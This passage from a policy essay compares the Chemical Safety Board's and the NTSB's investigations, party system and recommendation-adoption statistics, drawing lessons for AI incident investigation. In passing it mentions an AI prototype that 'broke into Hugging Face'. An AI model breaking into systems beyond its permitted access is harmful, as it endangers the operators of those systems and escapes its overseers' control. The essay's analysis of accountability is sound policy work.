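- **Ambient air.** A release must reach air that is open to the public, and Transocean said the public could not get to the well site. The judge replied that gas can travel a long way quickly.
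- **US territory.** Transocean said the accident had happened outside the United States. The judge pointed to a law that extends federal jurisdiction to installations attached to the outer continental shelf.

The court rejected all of Transocean's arguments. The legal test for a subpoena was also easy to meet. An agency has to show that it has a legitimate purpose, that the information is relevant to that purpose and not already in its possession, and that it has followed its own procedures. But the ruling came on 30 March 2013, almost three years after the explosion, and Transocean appealed. A divided appeals court upheld the order in September 2014. The board did not publish the last volumes of its report until 2016.

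None of Transocean's arguments was about whether the documents would help explain the deaths of eleven people. The company could delay the investigation because Congress had defined the board's jurisdiction with refineries and factories in mind, and an offshore rig was an awkward fit. AI will produce far more awkward cases. If a statute covered harm caused by a "deployed" model, for example, a developer could argue that the prototype that broke into Hugging Face had never been deployed. Legislators would do better to define an AI incident by its effects, and to require the company to hand over its records while the courts decide any challenge.

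### The backlog

Lawsuits are only one reason the board has been slow. For years it had a long queue of unfinished investigations, some dating back to 2016. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2021) and other organisations asked the chairperson, Katherine Lemos, for a plan to finish each one, with target dates.

The board began to clear its backlog in July 2022, under new leadership, and finished in December 2023. It issued 22 final reports in the three years to September 2025, more than in any earlier period of that length. This account comes from the board's leadership, which also claims to run one of the most efficient agencies in the federal government. The dates partly support that claim. The four reports the board published in the year to September 2025 took between 12 and just over 15 months. In August 2026 it completed its report on an explosion that had killed two people at a U.S.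 Steel plant in Pennsylvania a year earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast* (2026). But it can still be slow. At the end of September 2025, it had not finished its work on explosions at a Dow plant in Louisiana in July 2023.

During a delay of several years, other plants keep running with the same fault, and the people who could have acted on the report may have left by the time it comes out. The problem would be worse in AI, where a developer might replace the model several times before the report is published.

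### Independent of industry, exposed to government

Congress tried to protect the board from the rest of the government. The president can remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No other agency can direct the board's work or require it to get approval for its reports, testimony or budget requests before submitting them. Whenever the board sends a budget request to the White House, it must send Congress a copy.

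None of this guarantees the board any money. The CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* relays the president's proposal to give it $0 for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. According to Sherwood (2026), in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, this was Donald Trump's sixth attempt to defund the board since 2017. House Republicans instead proposed cutting its budget by more than 40%.

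The White House budget office gave Sherwood two reasons. It called the board "an unconstitutional independent agency" that intrudes on the president's control of the executive branch, and said the board duplicates the work of the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The second reason is weak because those agencies write and enforce rules, while the board often has to ask whether the rules were good enough. A regulator can also finish its case while the physical cause is still unknown, as happened at Longview. The constitutional objection is more serious for anyone designing a body to investigate AI incidents, because it would apply to any federal body whose members the president could not freely dismiss.

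Congress has so far kept the board open. It provided $14 million for fiscal 2026, according to ASSP's *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026), although the president had requested no money for that year either. That money covered the year ending 30 September 2026, and Sherwood warned in May that funding might run out before the Longview investigation ended. The board was still pursuing Yenkin-Majestic in October, and in November Nippon Dynawave still named it among the agencies overseeing the work on the tank.

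A government can weaken an investigator considerably without abolishing it. The CSB listed uncertainty about its funding among its main problems, and said a federal hiring freeze had stopped it from filling important technical and supervisory posts.

### Two members out of five

A president can also leave seats empty. The board has not had all five members since 2011, according to AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026). It has had only two since July 2025, when Catherine Sandoval retired early. Joe Biden nominated both remaining members, Sylvia Johnson and the chairperson, Steve Owens.

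The CSB normally needs three members for a quorum, but when it has fewer than three, those in office are enough. The board takes no action on a tied vote, so either of its two current members, Owens and Johnson, can block a report. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (May 2026) warned that if one of them left, the other could approve a budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations.

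That was correct when the inspector general wrote it. It followed from the CSB's *Board Order 028* (2025), which the board had amended the previous July. This was a change from 2020, when Lemos was the only member and planned to keep issuing final reports with a "quorum of one", according to Claims Journal's *Chemical Safety Watchdog To Proceed, With Only One Board Member* (2020). She conceded that this was not ideal but insisted that it was legal, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board moving forward with 'quorum of one,' adds staff*.

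On 23 June 2026, four weeks after the Longview disaster, Owens and Johnson reversed the rule. The CSB now lets a lone member approve reports and recommendations until a second member arrives. They had to act while both were still on the board, because a lone member cannot change the board's orders. A lone member still cannot lay off staff by abolishing their jobs, reorganise the agency or appoint outsiders to its senior posts. These limits seem intended to protect the agency from a single hostile appointee, though the order does not give that as a reason.

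The change solves the problem of a one-member board, but the board could soon be empty. If both members leave, a senior employee can keep the agency running, but no employee can approve a report or a recommendation. Johnson started on 3 February 2022, so her five-year term should end in early February 2027. The Senate confirmed Owens in the same year as Johnson, so Owens probably does not have much longer either. The cause of the Longview failure is unlikely to be known before late spring. Unless the Senate confirms somebody first, the staff could finish investigating the deaths of eleven people with no one to approve their report.

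## The party system: companies on the investigating team

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) includes company employees in its investigating teams, whereas the Chemical Safety Board lets a company's engineers criticise a test plan and watch the test but keeps them off the team. After a freight train derails, mechanics from the railway, a specialist from the tank cars' manufacturer and a member of the crew's union may all examine the wreck alongside the NTSB's investigators and under their direction.

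The NTSB also uses this arrangement, best known from air crashes, for railway, road, pipeline and shipping accidents. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) makes it responsible for investigating railway accidents that kill someone, cause substantial property damage or involve a passenger train. The criteria for pipeline accidents are similar but also include significant environmental harm. The NTSB chooses which road crashes to investigate and works with state authorities on them, and it shares responsibility for investigating shipping accidents with the Coast Guard.

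### Who may join

The investigator-in-charge, the NTSB employee running the case, chooses the parties. A party must be an organisation whose staff, activities or products were connected to the accident, and it must be able to send people with useful technical knowledge. The usual candidates, according to NTSB guidance (2024), are the operator, the makers of the vehicle and its engines, unions, whoever runs the port or rail depot, and the emergency services.

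The Federal Aviation Administration has a right to join the NTSB's air investigations, and the Coast Guard has a right to join its marine investigations. Everyone else, including companies, takes part at the NTSB's discretion. In an English inquest, by contrast, a company whose conduct is at issue has a legal right to take part.

The NTSB also controls whom a party sends. Lawyers and people who represent claimants or insurers may not serve. As far as practicable, a party's representative should not have been directly involved in the accident. The NTSB generally turns away executives who have no technical contribution to make, and it almost never accepts outside consultants, because it invites companies for their own specialists. An engineer whom the NTSB interviews as a witness may bring a lawyer, but the lawyer may not add to her testimony or argue for her employer.

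These rules keep litigation out of the working team, but they also exclude the people who were hurt. In Molly Russell's inquest, it was her family's lawyers who noticed what Meta had not handed over. A union may represent a dead train driver's interests in an NTSB investigation, but a passenger or pedestrian usually has nobody on the team.

### What a party signs

Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which the agency publishes with its guidance. Representatives agree to follow the directions of NTSB staff and to withhold nothing relevant to the accident. They also certify that they are taking part to help a safety investigation, not to prepare for a lawsuit. Lawyers can use the facts in court later, but neither the representatives nor their employers may claim legal privilege over information they received through the investigation.

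A company that reviews its own procedures because of an accident must tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over the findings. It can mark parts of them as privileged, but the NTSB decides whether those parts are relevant and whether the public needs to see them. The NTSB may also publish trade secrets if it needs them to support a key finding, a recommendation or its statement of the cause, but it must give the company at least ten days' notice. A developer's internal review of an AI incident would be very valuable to an outside investigator if it were shared on the same terms.

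The undertaking also limits what a party can say. A party needs the investigator-in-charge's approval to release information from the investigation before the NTSB does. It can share that information with employees who need it to fix a safety problem. It must not offer the public its own analysis of the accident before the NTSB adopts its final report, which often takes a year or two.

A party can still talk about its products in general. The NTSB's rule of thumb is that a company may publish after an accident any facts it could have published before it, according to BloombergQuint's *NTSB Is Said to Have Kicked Tesla Off Fatal Crash Probe* (2018).

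### From the wreck to the vote

Work begins with a meeting near the accident site, where the investigator-in-charge names the parties and divides their people into groups. One group might look at how the crew ran the train and another at how people survived or died. An NTSB investigator chairs each group. A party joins only the groups it can help, so a signalling company would not normally help examine a wheel bearing.

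Group members must bring their findings to the chair before they tell their own company. The groups usually meet at the end of each working day to compare findings and plan next steps. Before leaving the site, the members of each group review its field notes together and sign them. A member who disagrees still signs, but writes the objection into the notes.

The chair later writes a factual report from the notes and sends the draft to the group for comments. The members don't have to agree with it, and the NTSB makes the final decision on its contents. The signatures are still useful, because a railway will find it hard to dispute a bearing's temperature in its final submission if its own mechanic signed for the reading.

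After that, according to NTSB's *The Party System*, the parties take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. They may submit proposed findings, probable cause and recommendations, with copies to the other parties, and the NTSB puts these submissions in the public file. The NTSB's members then discuss and vote on the report at a public meeting, during which the parties cannot speak to them.

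Gathering facts also involves some analysis. Someone has to decide which parts to test and which records to request, and those choices limit the conclusions anyone can draw later. The NTSB deals with this by keeping sole authority over when and how to test evidence. But if only the manufacturer knows a certain log exists, an investigator may not know to ask for it.

### What each side gets out of it

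The NTSB has around 400 staff and handles roughly 2,500 cases a year, about four-fifths of them in aviation. It could not employ an expert on every locomotive, pressure valve and driving system. The parties supply those experts and generally provide the documents too. BloombergQuint reported that the NTSB had rarely used its subpoena power.

A party learns early what went wrong and can start to fix it, which the NTSB gives as one purpose of the system. If a bearing failed because of a design fault, its maker should not have to wait two years to find out. A party can also correct mistakes before they reach the final report and put its own account on the record.

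A company also has a more self-interested reason to take part. Accidents lead to lawsuits, and a party's engineers see the physical evidence before the NTSB releases it to the claimants' experts. The ban on lawyers and the promise about privilege reduce this advantage but can't remove it, because the engineers go back to an employer that is also a defendant.

### RAND's evaluation

The main outside evaluation is *Safety in the Skies*, which the research institute RAND published in summary in 1999 and in full in 2000. Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, requested the study after several major air crashes had stretched the agency's resources. It covers the whole agency, including its staffing, training and laboratories.

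The study came during a controversy over the party system. In 1996 the centre fuel tank of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded, killing all 230 people on board. Boeing was a party to the investigation and told the NTSB it had no studies that would prove or disprove the theory that vapour in the tank had ignited. It later emerged that Boeing had studied the problem on military versions of the 747. According to Salon (1999), Boeing's role in the investigation set off much of the controversy about parties.

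In their RAND study, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system worked well under most circumstances, but they thought its conflicts of interest were inherent and could damage an investigation's integrity, or at least its reputation. They also thought the NTSB was ill-equipped to lead its own teams because it lacked training and facilities and had poor control of information.

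Lebow had told Congress in May 1999 that NTSB staff worked 52 hours a week on average, compared with 42 in the industry, and that 40% of the agency's most experienced employees reported getting no training. This affects independence because an exhausted investigator whose knowledge is out of date will find it harder to notice when a manufacturer's engineer has left something out.

RAND advised the NTSB to keep the parties but strengthen the process, partly by getting more expertise from people with no stake in the outcome. It also wanted fuller statements of what caused an accident. These should also make the parties' conflicts of interest less of a problem, because companies have less to gain from steering the NTSB towards one convenient cause if the NTSB regularly names several.

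RAND's verdict that the party system "works well" is an informed judgement rather than a measured effect, because RAND could not compare the NTSB's investigations with otherwise similar ones that had no parties. The study also dealt with aviation. Its point about conflicts of interest applies just as much to railways and roads, where the parties are also likely to be defendants. But its favourable verdict may not, because other kinds of accident don't always involve such well-matched opponents. An airliner crash usually involves an airline, an aircraft maker, an engine maker and a pilots' union, all with technical knowledge and different interests. If the manufacturer blames the pilots, their union can answer in detail.

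The Congressional Research Service (2006) still listed the NTSB's heavy reliance on experts with a stake in the outcome as a concern that Congress might examine. It noted that some experts wanted the agency to have closer ties with government laboratories and universities. It also described worries that industry was lobbying NTSB officials over the scope and wording of findings.

The investigation rules did not change substantially until 2017, twenty years after their previous revision. The older rules required a signed party statement only in aviation, and the new ones required it for every kind of transport. The revision also put the duty to share internal reviews into the rules. These were sensible changes, but they came too long after RAND's study for RAND to deserve much of the credit. They tightened the terms on which companies took part but did little to reduce the NTSB's reliance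 on those companies.

### Uber and the crash in Tempe

The new rules soon applied to a new kind of accident. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone, which was playing a television programme.

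Uber's self-driving unit became a party to the investigation. The NTSB needed its help because the explanation lay in the logs and design of software that nobody outside Uber knew well. The investigators found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. After each change, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The company had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's automatic braking while the computer was driving.

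In November 2019 the NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its test drivers badly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. It blamed these failures on the company's inadequate safety culture and criticised Arizona's oversight of the tests. Uber had made changes well before then. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two employees in each car.

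Uber's part in the investigation is probably the best example of a technology company helping to explain its own system without controlling the conclusions. The investigators blamed the test driver first, which was arguably the least damaging outcome for Uber, but they also harshly criticised its management. If the company had hoped to keep their attention on the driver, it failed.

It was also a fairly easy case. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. Uber therefore had less to lose by being open than a company with years of litigation ahead.

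### Tesla leaves, or Tesla is removed

Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X hit a highway divider in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. He had been using Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed but relies on the driver to pay attention. Tesla joined the NTSB's investigation as a party, and its representative signed the agreement.

Within days, Tesla published data from the crash and claimed that Huang's hands had not been on the wheel for the last six seconds. On 1 April, an NTSB spokesman said the agency was unhappy. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied on Twitter the next day: "Lot of respect for NTSB, but NHTSA regulates cars, not NTSB" (Fortune, 2018). NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the road safety regulator. Musk said Tesla would always release critical crash data at once because it would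 be unsafe not to.

The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, warned Musk on 6 April that the agency typically removes parties who break the rules. Musk said Tesla wanted to stay. Huang's family had hired a law firm, and on about 10 April Tesla issued another statement without telling the NTSB, this time blaming Huang. Sumwalt told Musk on 11 April that Tesla was no longer a party. The next day he sent a letter, which the NTSB (2018) put in the public file, describing the statement as "incomplete, analytical in nature" and speculative about the cause.

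Tesla gave a different account, announcing on the evening of 11 April that it had withdrawn because the agreement stopped it from releasing information about Autopilot for more than a year. It said it would continue to give the NTSB technical help. Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* that the company withdrew to pre-empt its removal.

Tesla's complaint has some merit, because a year is a long time to keep quiet about a possible defect in cars that people drive every day. But the rules already provided for urgent warnings. A party can ask the investigator-in-charge for permission to alert its customers, and the NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes its investigation. In its public statements, Tesla said that the driver who died had not been paying attention, but did not warn other drivers that Autopilot might steer them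 into a divider.

The NTSB's preliminary findings that June showed why it wants a single source of information. Tesla had correctly reported that the car did not detect Huang's hands on the wheel in the last six seconds. But it had left out that the car steered left, towards the divider, and sped up from 62 to about 71 miles an hour in the final three seconds without braking. In its final conclusions in 2020, the NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's steering and to Huang's inattention, probably because of a game on his phone. It added that Tesla had done too little to check that drivers were watching the road.

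### Norfolk Southern and East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing overheated on a Norfolk Southern freight train, and 38 of its cars derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Some carried hazardous chemicals, and a fire broke out. The railway's contractors warned that the vinyl chloride on board might be undergoing a chain reaction that could make a tank explode. Three days after the derailment, the officials in charge let the contractors blow open five tank cars of the chemical and burn the contents.

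Norfolk Southern and OxyVinyls, the company that made the vinyl chloride, were both parties to the investigation, and they disagreed about whether the burn was necessary. OxyVinyls' experts had told the contractors that no such reaction was taking place, while Norfolk Southern defended the decision to burn. In June 2024 the NTSB concluded that the burn had been unnecessary and that OxyVinyls' view had never reached the official who had to decide.

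Here the party system worked much as its supporters would hope. The railway had an interest in showing that the tanks were about to explode, but OxyVinyls, another party to the investigation, knew more about the chemical and had strong reason to object. OxyVinyls had its own interests too, so the NTSB still had to check both accounts against the evidence, such as the temperature readings from the tanks.

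At the same public meeting, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called Norfolk Southern's conduct as a party "unprecedented and reprehensible". She said the company had delayed or failed to provide information investigators needed, and had tried to manufacture evidence outside the party process. She also described a meeting at which she and colleagues took a remark by one of the company's executives as a threat.

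Norfolk Southern rejected the criticism and said it had cooperated fully and ethically. Homendy led an agency that felt badly treated, and no court or outside inquiry has tested her claims. Still, NTSB chairs do not lightly make serious public accusations against a company the agency will have to work with again.

The NTSB expelled Tesla within three weeks of the crash for publishing its own data. It let Norfolk Southern remain a party to the end, even though the railway had done worse things, if Homendy's account is right.

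### The driverless car investigations of 2026

Tesla is again a party in the investigation of a crash on 19 June 2026, when a Model 3 travelling at more than 70 miles an hour crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver had engaged what Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more advanced driver-assistance system that still requires a human to stay in charge. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) names Tesla and the Harris County Sheriff's Office as the parties.

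On 22 June, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 miles an hour. The NTSB opened its investigation two days later, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026). Elluswamy posted before any party agreement existed, so he could not have broken one.

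The preliminary findings in July largely supported him, but the problem remains because the company still chose which facts to publish and had a two-day head start. Any company that receives data directly from its product, including an AI developer, could do the same.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is a party to two investigations. One concerns a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January. The car was going 17 miles an hour when she ran out from between stopped vehicles, and she reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) lists the local police department as the other party to that investigation.

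The other Waymo investigation concerns cars that drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Its parties are Waymo and the school district. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January in which nobody was hurt. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for the bus, then sent a query to a person in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The person answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Talk1370 (2026) reported that the NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to the investigation.

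The road safety regulator has been looking into the same problem. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, and in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had finished installing the new software (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, 2026). Unlike the NTSB, the regulator can press for another recall, but the NTSB is better placed to ask why the person in Michigan gave the wrong answer and why the car relied on it.

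In each of these three cases, the only other party is a local public body. The Austin school district can help a good deal, because it reported the incidents and its buses carry cameras, so the NTSB doesn't have to rely on Waymo's video. But a school district can't challenge Waymo's explanation of its own software the way OxyVinyls could challenge a railway about vinyl chloride. The NTSB's staff must do that themselves or find an outside expert, which is roughly what RAND recommended about 25 years ago.

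### What expulsion can and cannot do

A company that loses party status loses its place in the working groups and its early view of the evidence. Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash* pointed out that the company might not see some of the investigators' findings until the public does. The company's legal duties stay the same. The NTSB can still issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce, enter the accident site, copy records and take possession of wreckage. After removing Tesla, the agency said it still expected the company to answer requests for data, according to ISHN's *Tesla kicked out of NTSB investigation* (2018).

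The NTSB also loses help when it expels a company. It can still subpoena log files, but a subpoena won't get an engineer to volunteer that one of the timestamps is unreliable. This may be why the agency so rarely expels anyone. Before Tesla, it had removed the air traffic controllers' union from an investigation in 2009, American Airlines in 2010, and the cargo airline UPS and its pilots' union in 2014.

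How much a company minds being expelled from an investigation depends on what it wants. An aircraft maker deals with the NTSB after almost every crash of one of its planes, and it needs the evidence quickly in case other planes have the same fault. Tesla already had the data from Huang's car and wanted to discuss it publicly. Expulsion from the Mountain View investigation allowed it to do that, and it remained a party to two other investigations of its cars.

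The NTSB's rules also allow it to suspend a party, which is milder than expulsion. In June 2024, Boeing gave journalists unreleased details about a door panel that had blown out of one of its airliners. The NTSB kept Boeing as a party, but cut off its access to the information that the investigation was producing and barred it from questioning witnesses at the public hearing. This seems better than expulsion, because the company keeps its obligations as a party but loses the main benefit.

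Neither penalty does much to prevent concealment. Tesla and Boeing broke the rules in public, so the NTSB found out at once. Withholding a document breaks a more important rule, but the NTSB can punish a company for it only after learning that the document exists. In the TWA Flight 800 investigation, the NTSB took about three years to learn of Boeing's earlier study.

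## How often recommendations are adopted

Coroners, the CSB and the NTSB have to persuade others to act on their findings, so much of the value of their work depends on what recipients do with their recommendations. The CSB has issued 1,061 recommendations and closed 932 of them, or 88%, leaving 129 open. "Closed" means only that the board has stopped tracking the recommendation. Some of the 932 went to companies that refused them or never replied, so 88% is not the adoption rate.

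### From recommendation to change

In August 2020, Hurricane Laura damaged a plant near Lake Charles, Louisiana, owned by the pool chemical maker Bio-Lab, and a fire there released toxic gas. In April 2023 the CSB recommended that Bio-Lab analyse the hazards in every building where it processed or stored one disinfectant, and repeat the analysis at least every five years. In March 2026 the CSB still listed the recommendation as open, because Bio-Lab had promised suitable action but had not finished it. The board later voted to close it as acceptable, according to the CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*.

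Before the board's members voted, the recipient had replied to the recommendation, promised to act and then acted, and the board's staff had checked the action. Published figures measure different stages of this process. Those on English coroners' reports mostly count replies, while the CSB's closure rate counts decisions to stop tracking a recommendation. Neither shows whether Bio-Lab will repeat its analysis in five years or whether the analysis will prevent another fire.

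The CSB uses nine status codes. The table gives the number of recommendations under each in January 2017, from the CSB's *Recommendations Statistics*.

| Status | What it means | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Closed: acceptable action | The recipient did what the board asked | 501 |
| Closed: acceptable alternative action | The recipient met the aim in another way | 8 |
| Closed: exceeds recommended action | The recipient did more than the board asked | 14 |
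| Closed: no longer applicable | Events overtook it, for example because the plant shut | 44 |
| Closed: reconsidered or superseded | The board accepted an objection or issued a replacement | 9 |
| Closed: unacceptable action or no response | The recipient refused or ignored it, and the board gave up | 23 |
| Open: acceptable response | The recipient has promised suitable action | 52 |
| Open: awaiting response or evaluation | The recipient has not replied properly, or the board has not judged the reply | 120 |
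| Open: unacceptable response | The recipient refused or ignored it, and the board is still trying | 17 |

If a recipient refuses a recommendation or does not reply within 270 days, the board can keep it open, hoping to change the recipient's mind. If the board loses hope, it can close the recommendation, which raises the closure rate even though nothing has changed at the plant. The board closed four recommendations to AL Solutions this way after a fatal dust explosion, according to the CSB's *Open Government*.

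The "no longer applicable" status is more innocent, but it would be a problem for AI. The CSB gave that status to all three of its recommendations to the paper company Evergreen Packaging. Factories usually last for decades, whereas a developer may retire a model within a year. A recommendation to fix one model could soon lapse even if the next model had the same fault. An investigator would therefore do better to address how the developer trains or tests its models.

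Several success rates can be calculated from the table. The board had closed 76% of the recommendations it had issued by then. Recipients had carried out 523, counting those where they met the aim in another way or did more than the board asked. That is 66% of all recommendations issued, 87% of those closed, and 96% of those closed if we exclude the ones the board had dropped as obsolete, reconsidered or replaced. The 66% figure understates success because many recipients still had time to act, while the 96% figure leaves out every refusal the board was still contesting. A fairer method would be to count how many of one year's recommendations had been carried out ten years later.

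In its performance report for the year to September 2025, the CSB described all 902 recommendations it had closed by then as "successfully closed", and it used the closure rate to measure its own performance. The description can't be right, because recipients had not carried out 76 of the recommendations the board had closed by January 2017. Even if they had carried out every one it closed afterwards, at most 856 of the 1,061 recommendations, or 81%, would have led to the action the board wanted. The real figure must be lower, since the Evergreen recommendations are among the later closures.

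### Companies and regulators

A board's adoption rate also depends on who receives its recommendations. Suppose companies adopt 90% of the recommendations they receive and regulators adopt 40%. If a board sends 80 of its 100 recommendations to companies and 20 to regulators, 72 + 8 = 80 will be adopted. If it sends 30 to companies and 70 to regulators, 27 + 28 = 55 will be adopted. In general, the adoption rate is 0.4 + 0.5*f*, where *f* is the share sent to companies.

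One board would score 25 points higher even if both were equally good at finding causes and equally persuasive with each kind of recipient. The lower-scoring board might well have done more for safety, because it persuaded regulators to act 28 times, compared with 8 for the other board, and a regulation can cover every plant in the country.

The 90% and 40% are invented, but the CSB has published enough to allow a rough comparison. The CSB's *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022) covers 156 recommendations that the board closed in the five years to September 2019. Recipients had not carried out 45 of them, or 29%. The report's figures also imply a breakdown by what the board had asked for:

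- **Regulations.** Recipients carried out 18 of 31 recommendations to change a federal, state or local regulation (58%).
- **Industry guides and technical standards.** They carried out 28 of 34 (82%).
- **Public warnings and announcements.** They carried out all four.
- **Everything else.** They carried out 61 of 87 (70%). About two-thirds of these asked an organisation to fix its own site or management.

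These counts are small, and they exclude open recommendations, which can stay open for decades when a regulator refuses to adopt them. The 58% for regulations is therefore probably too high. The figure for organisations may be too low, because some plants will have closed before anyone could fix them.

The share of closures without action also seems to have grown. It was 25 out of 201 in the previous five years, according to *Fiscal Year 2015 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (Tinney, 2015), although that count excludes recommendations the board had reconsidered or replaced. From January 2007 to September 2009, it was 10 out of 78, according to the CSB's *Fiscal Year 2010 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2010). The closure rate doesn't show this change because it counts recommendations that were refused and then dropped by the board the same way as those that were carried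 out.

### The transport board's refusals

The NTSB's figures have a similar weakness. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable in 2025, so recipients had satisfied it in 90% of the cases it closed. The rate was 84% for agencies of the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard, and 94% for everyone else, including companies, states and trade bodies.

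The NTSB also reports how many recommendations federal transport agencies have refused or answered inadequately while it keeps the case open. Leaving out the Federal Aviation Administration, the figures for 2025 were:

| Recipient | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Open, unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
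| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Federal Transit Administration | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Office of the Secretary of Transportation | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **27** | **1** | **137** |

Outside aviation, these agencies satisfied the NTSB in 27 of the 28 cases it closed, or 96%. The road safety regulator satisfied it in every closed case, but the NTSB was still waiting for an acceptable response from the regulator on 62 other recommendations. Dividing the open cases by the closed ones would not give a meaningful rate, because the open cases built up over many years and the closed ones come from a single year. However, an acceptance rate that leaves out 137 unacceptable responses is also of little use.

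The refusals matter for AI because the same regulator oversees driver-assistance software. The NTSB has also had mixed results so far when it has addressed recommendations directly to the manufacturers.

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry in Florida, killing the car's driver. When the NTSB finished its investigation in September 2017, it asked Tesla and five other carmakers to stop drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for, and to find better ways to detect when a driver had stopped paying attention. The other five replied, but Sumwalt, still the NTSB's chairman, told a public meeting in February 2020 that Tesla had not. Homendy, who succeeded him, complained to Musk in October 2021 that the company still had not.

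Tesla had made some changes by then. In 2021 it began using a camera inside the car to check whether drivers were watching the road, a change that a count of replies would miss. In December 2023, after regulators had investigated for more than two years, it recalled about two million cars in the United States to add warnings and controls to Autopilot. The recall suggests that Tesla took a regulator that could demand a recall more seriously than an investigator it could ignore.

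### Twenty years without a dust standard

An investigative body could raise its adoption rate by asking for less. After a gas leak at an oilfield site in Texas, the CSB asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, for a safety bulletin or something similar, and OSHA complied. In 2025 the pipeline regulator satisfied the NTSB by publishing a bulletin that encouraged companies to adopt safety management systems. Both requests were reasonable, but each counts as much in the statistics as a new law.

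OSHA has responded very differently to a harder request, the CSB's November 2006 recommendation that it write a combustible dust standard for general industry. Fine particles of sugar, flour, metal or wood can explode when they hang in the air near a flame or spark. A CSB study identified 281 combustible dust incidents between 1980 and 2005, which killed 119 workers and injured 718 (CSB, 2018).

Just over a year later, in February 2008, dust explosions at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers. In April 2009 OSHA announced that it would write a standard, and later that year the board sent it a second recommendation, asking it to hurry. OSHA held public meetings and consulted experts, but then had to convene a panel to hear from small businesses. According to the CSB's *Rulemaking Watch*, the panel's date slipped from April 2011 to October 2016, a few months or a year at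 a time. In 2017 OSHA abandoned the standard, citing limited resources and other priorities. That May, dust explosions at the Didion corn mill in Wisconsin killed five people.

OSHA took other steps on dust, including enforcement and education. By February 2012, every other recipient of the board's recommendations after the Imperial Sugar explosion had carried them out, according to Safety+Health's *CSB gives status report on recommendations; notes lack of combustible dust standard* (2012). The adoption rate was high, but the missing combustible dust standard was the recommendation that would have imposed legal duties on other companies with the same hazard.

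In 2013 the CSB tried public criticism, voting to label OSHA's responses to seven recommendations on dust and other hazards as unacceptable. It kept the recommendations open because it still thought the changes would save lives. One of the seven, on storage tanks, was already ten years old, according to the CSB's *Staff Evaluation Summaries*.

In December 2023, at the end of its Didion investigation, the board replaced four earlier recommendations for a dust standard with a new, more detailed one. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) on the Imperial Sugar recommendation records it as closed and superseded, and notes that OSHA "never issued a standard". The board had a sensible reason for the change. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) for the Didion recommendation lists 13 things that a standard should cover, from engineering controls to training. But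 the change had a perverse effect on the statistics, because four recommendations were now counted as closed and only one was added as open, though OSHA was no closer to issuing a standard.

The recommendation was 20 years old in November 2026. AIHA (2026) reported in February that the National Fire Protection Association, a private body that writes fire standards, had published a dust standard that matches several of the board's requests. Such standards bind a company only if a law or contract requires it to follow them. In August AIHA (2026) reported that all three of the board's recommendations to OSHA from the Didion investigation remained open.

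The board asked the right agency, had the evidence, and kept asking under several chairs and presidents. The Secretary of Labor, who oversees OSHA, is even legally required to respond to the board. But issuing a federal regulation takes years of work and makes enemies, and an investigator cannot force a regulator to start.

### Whether the changes last

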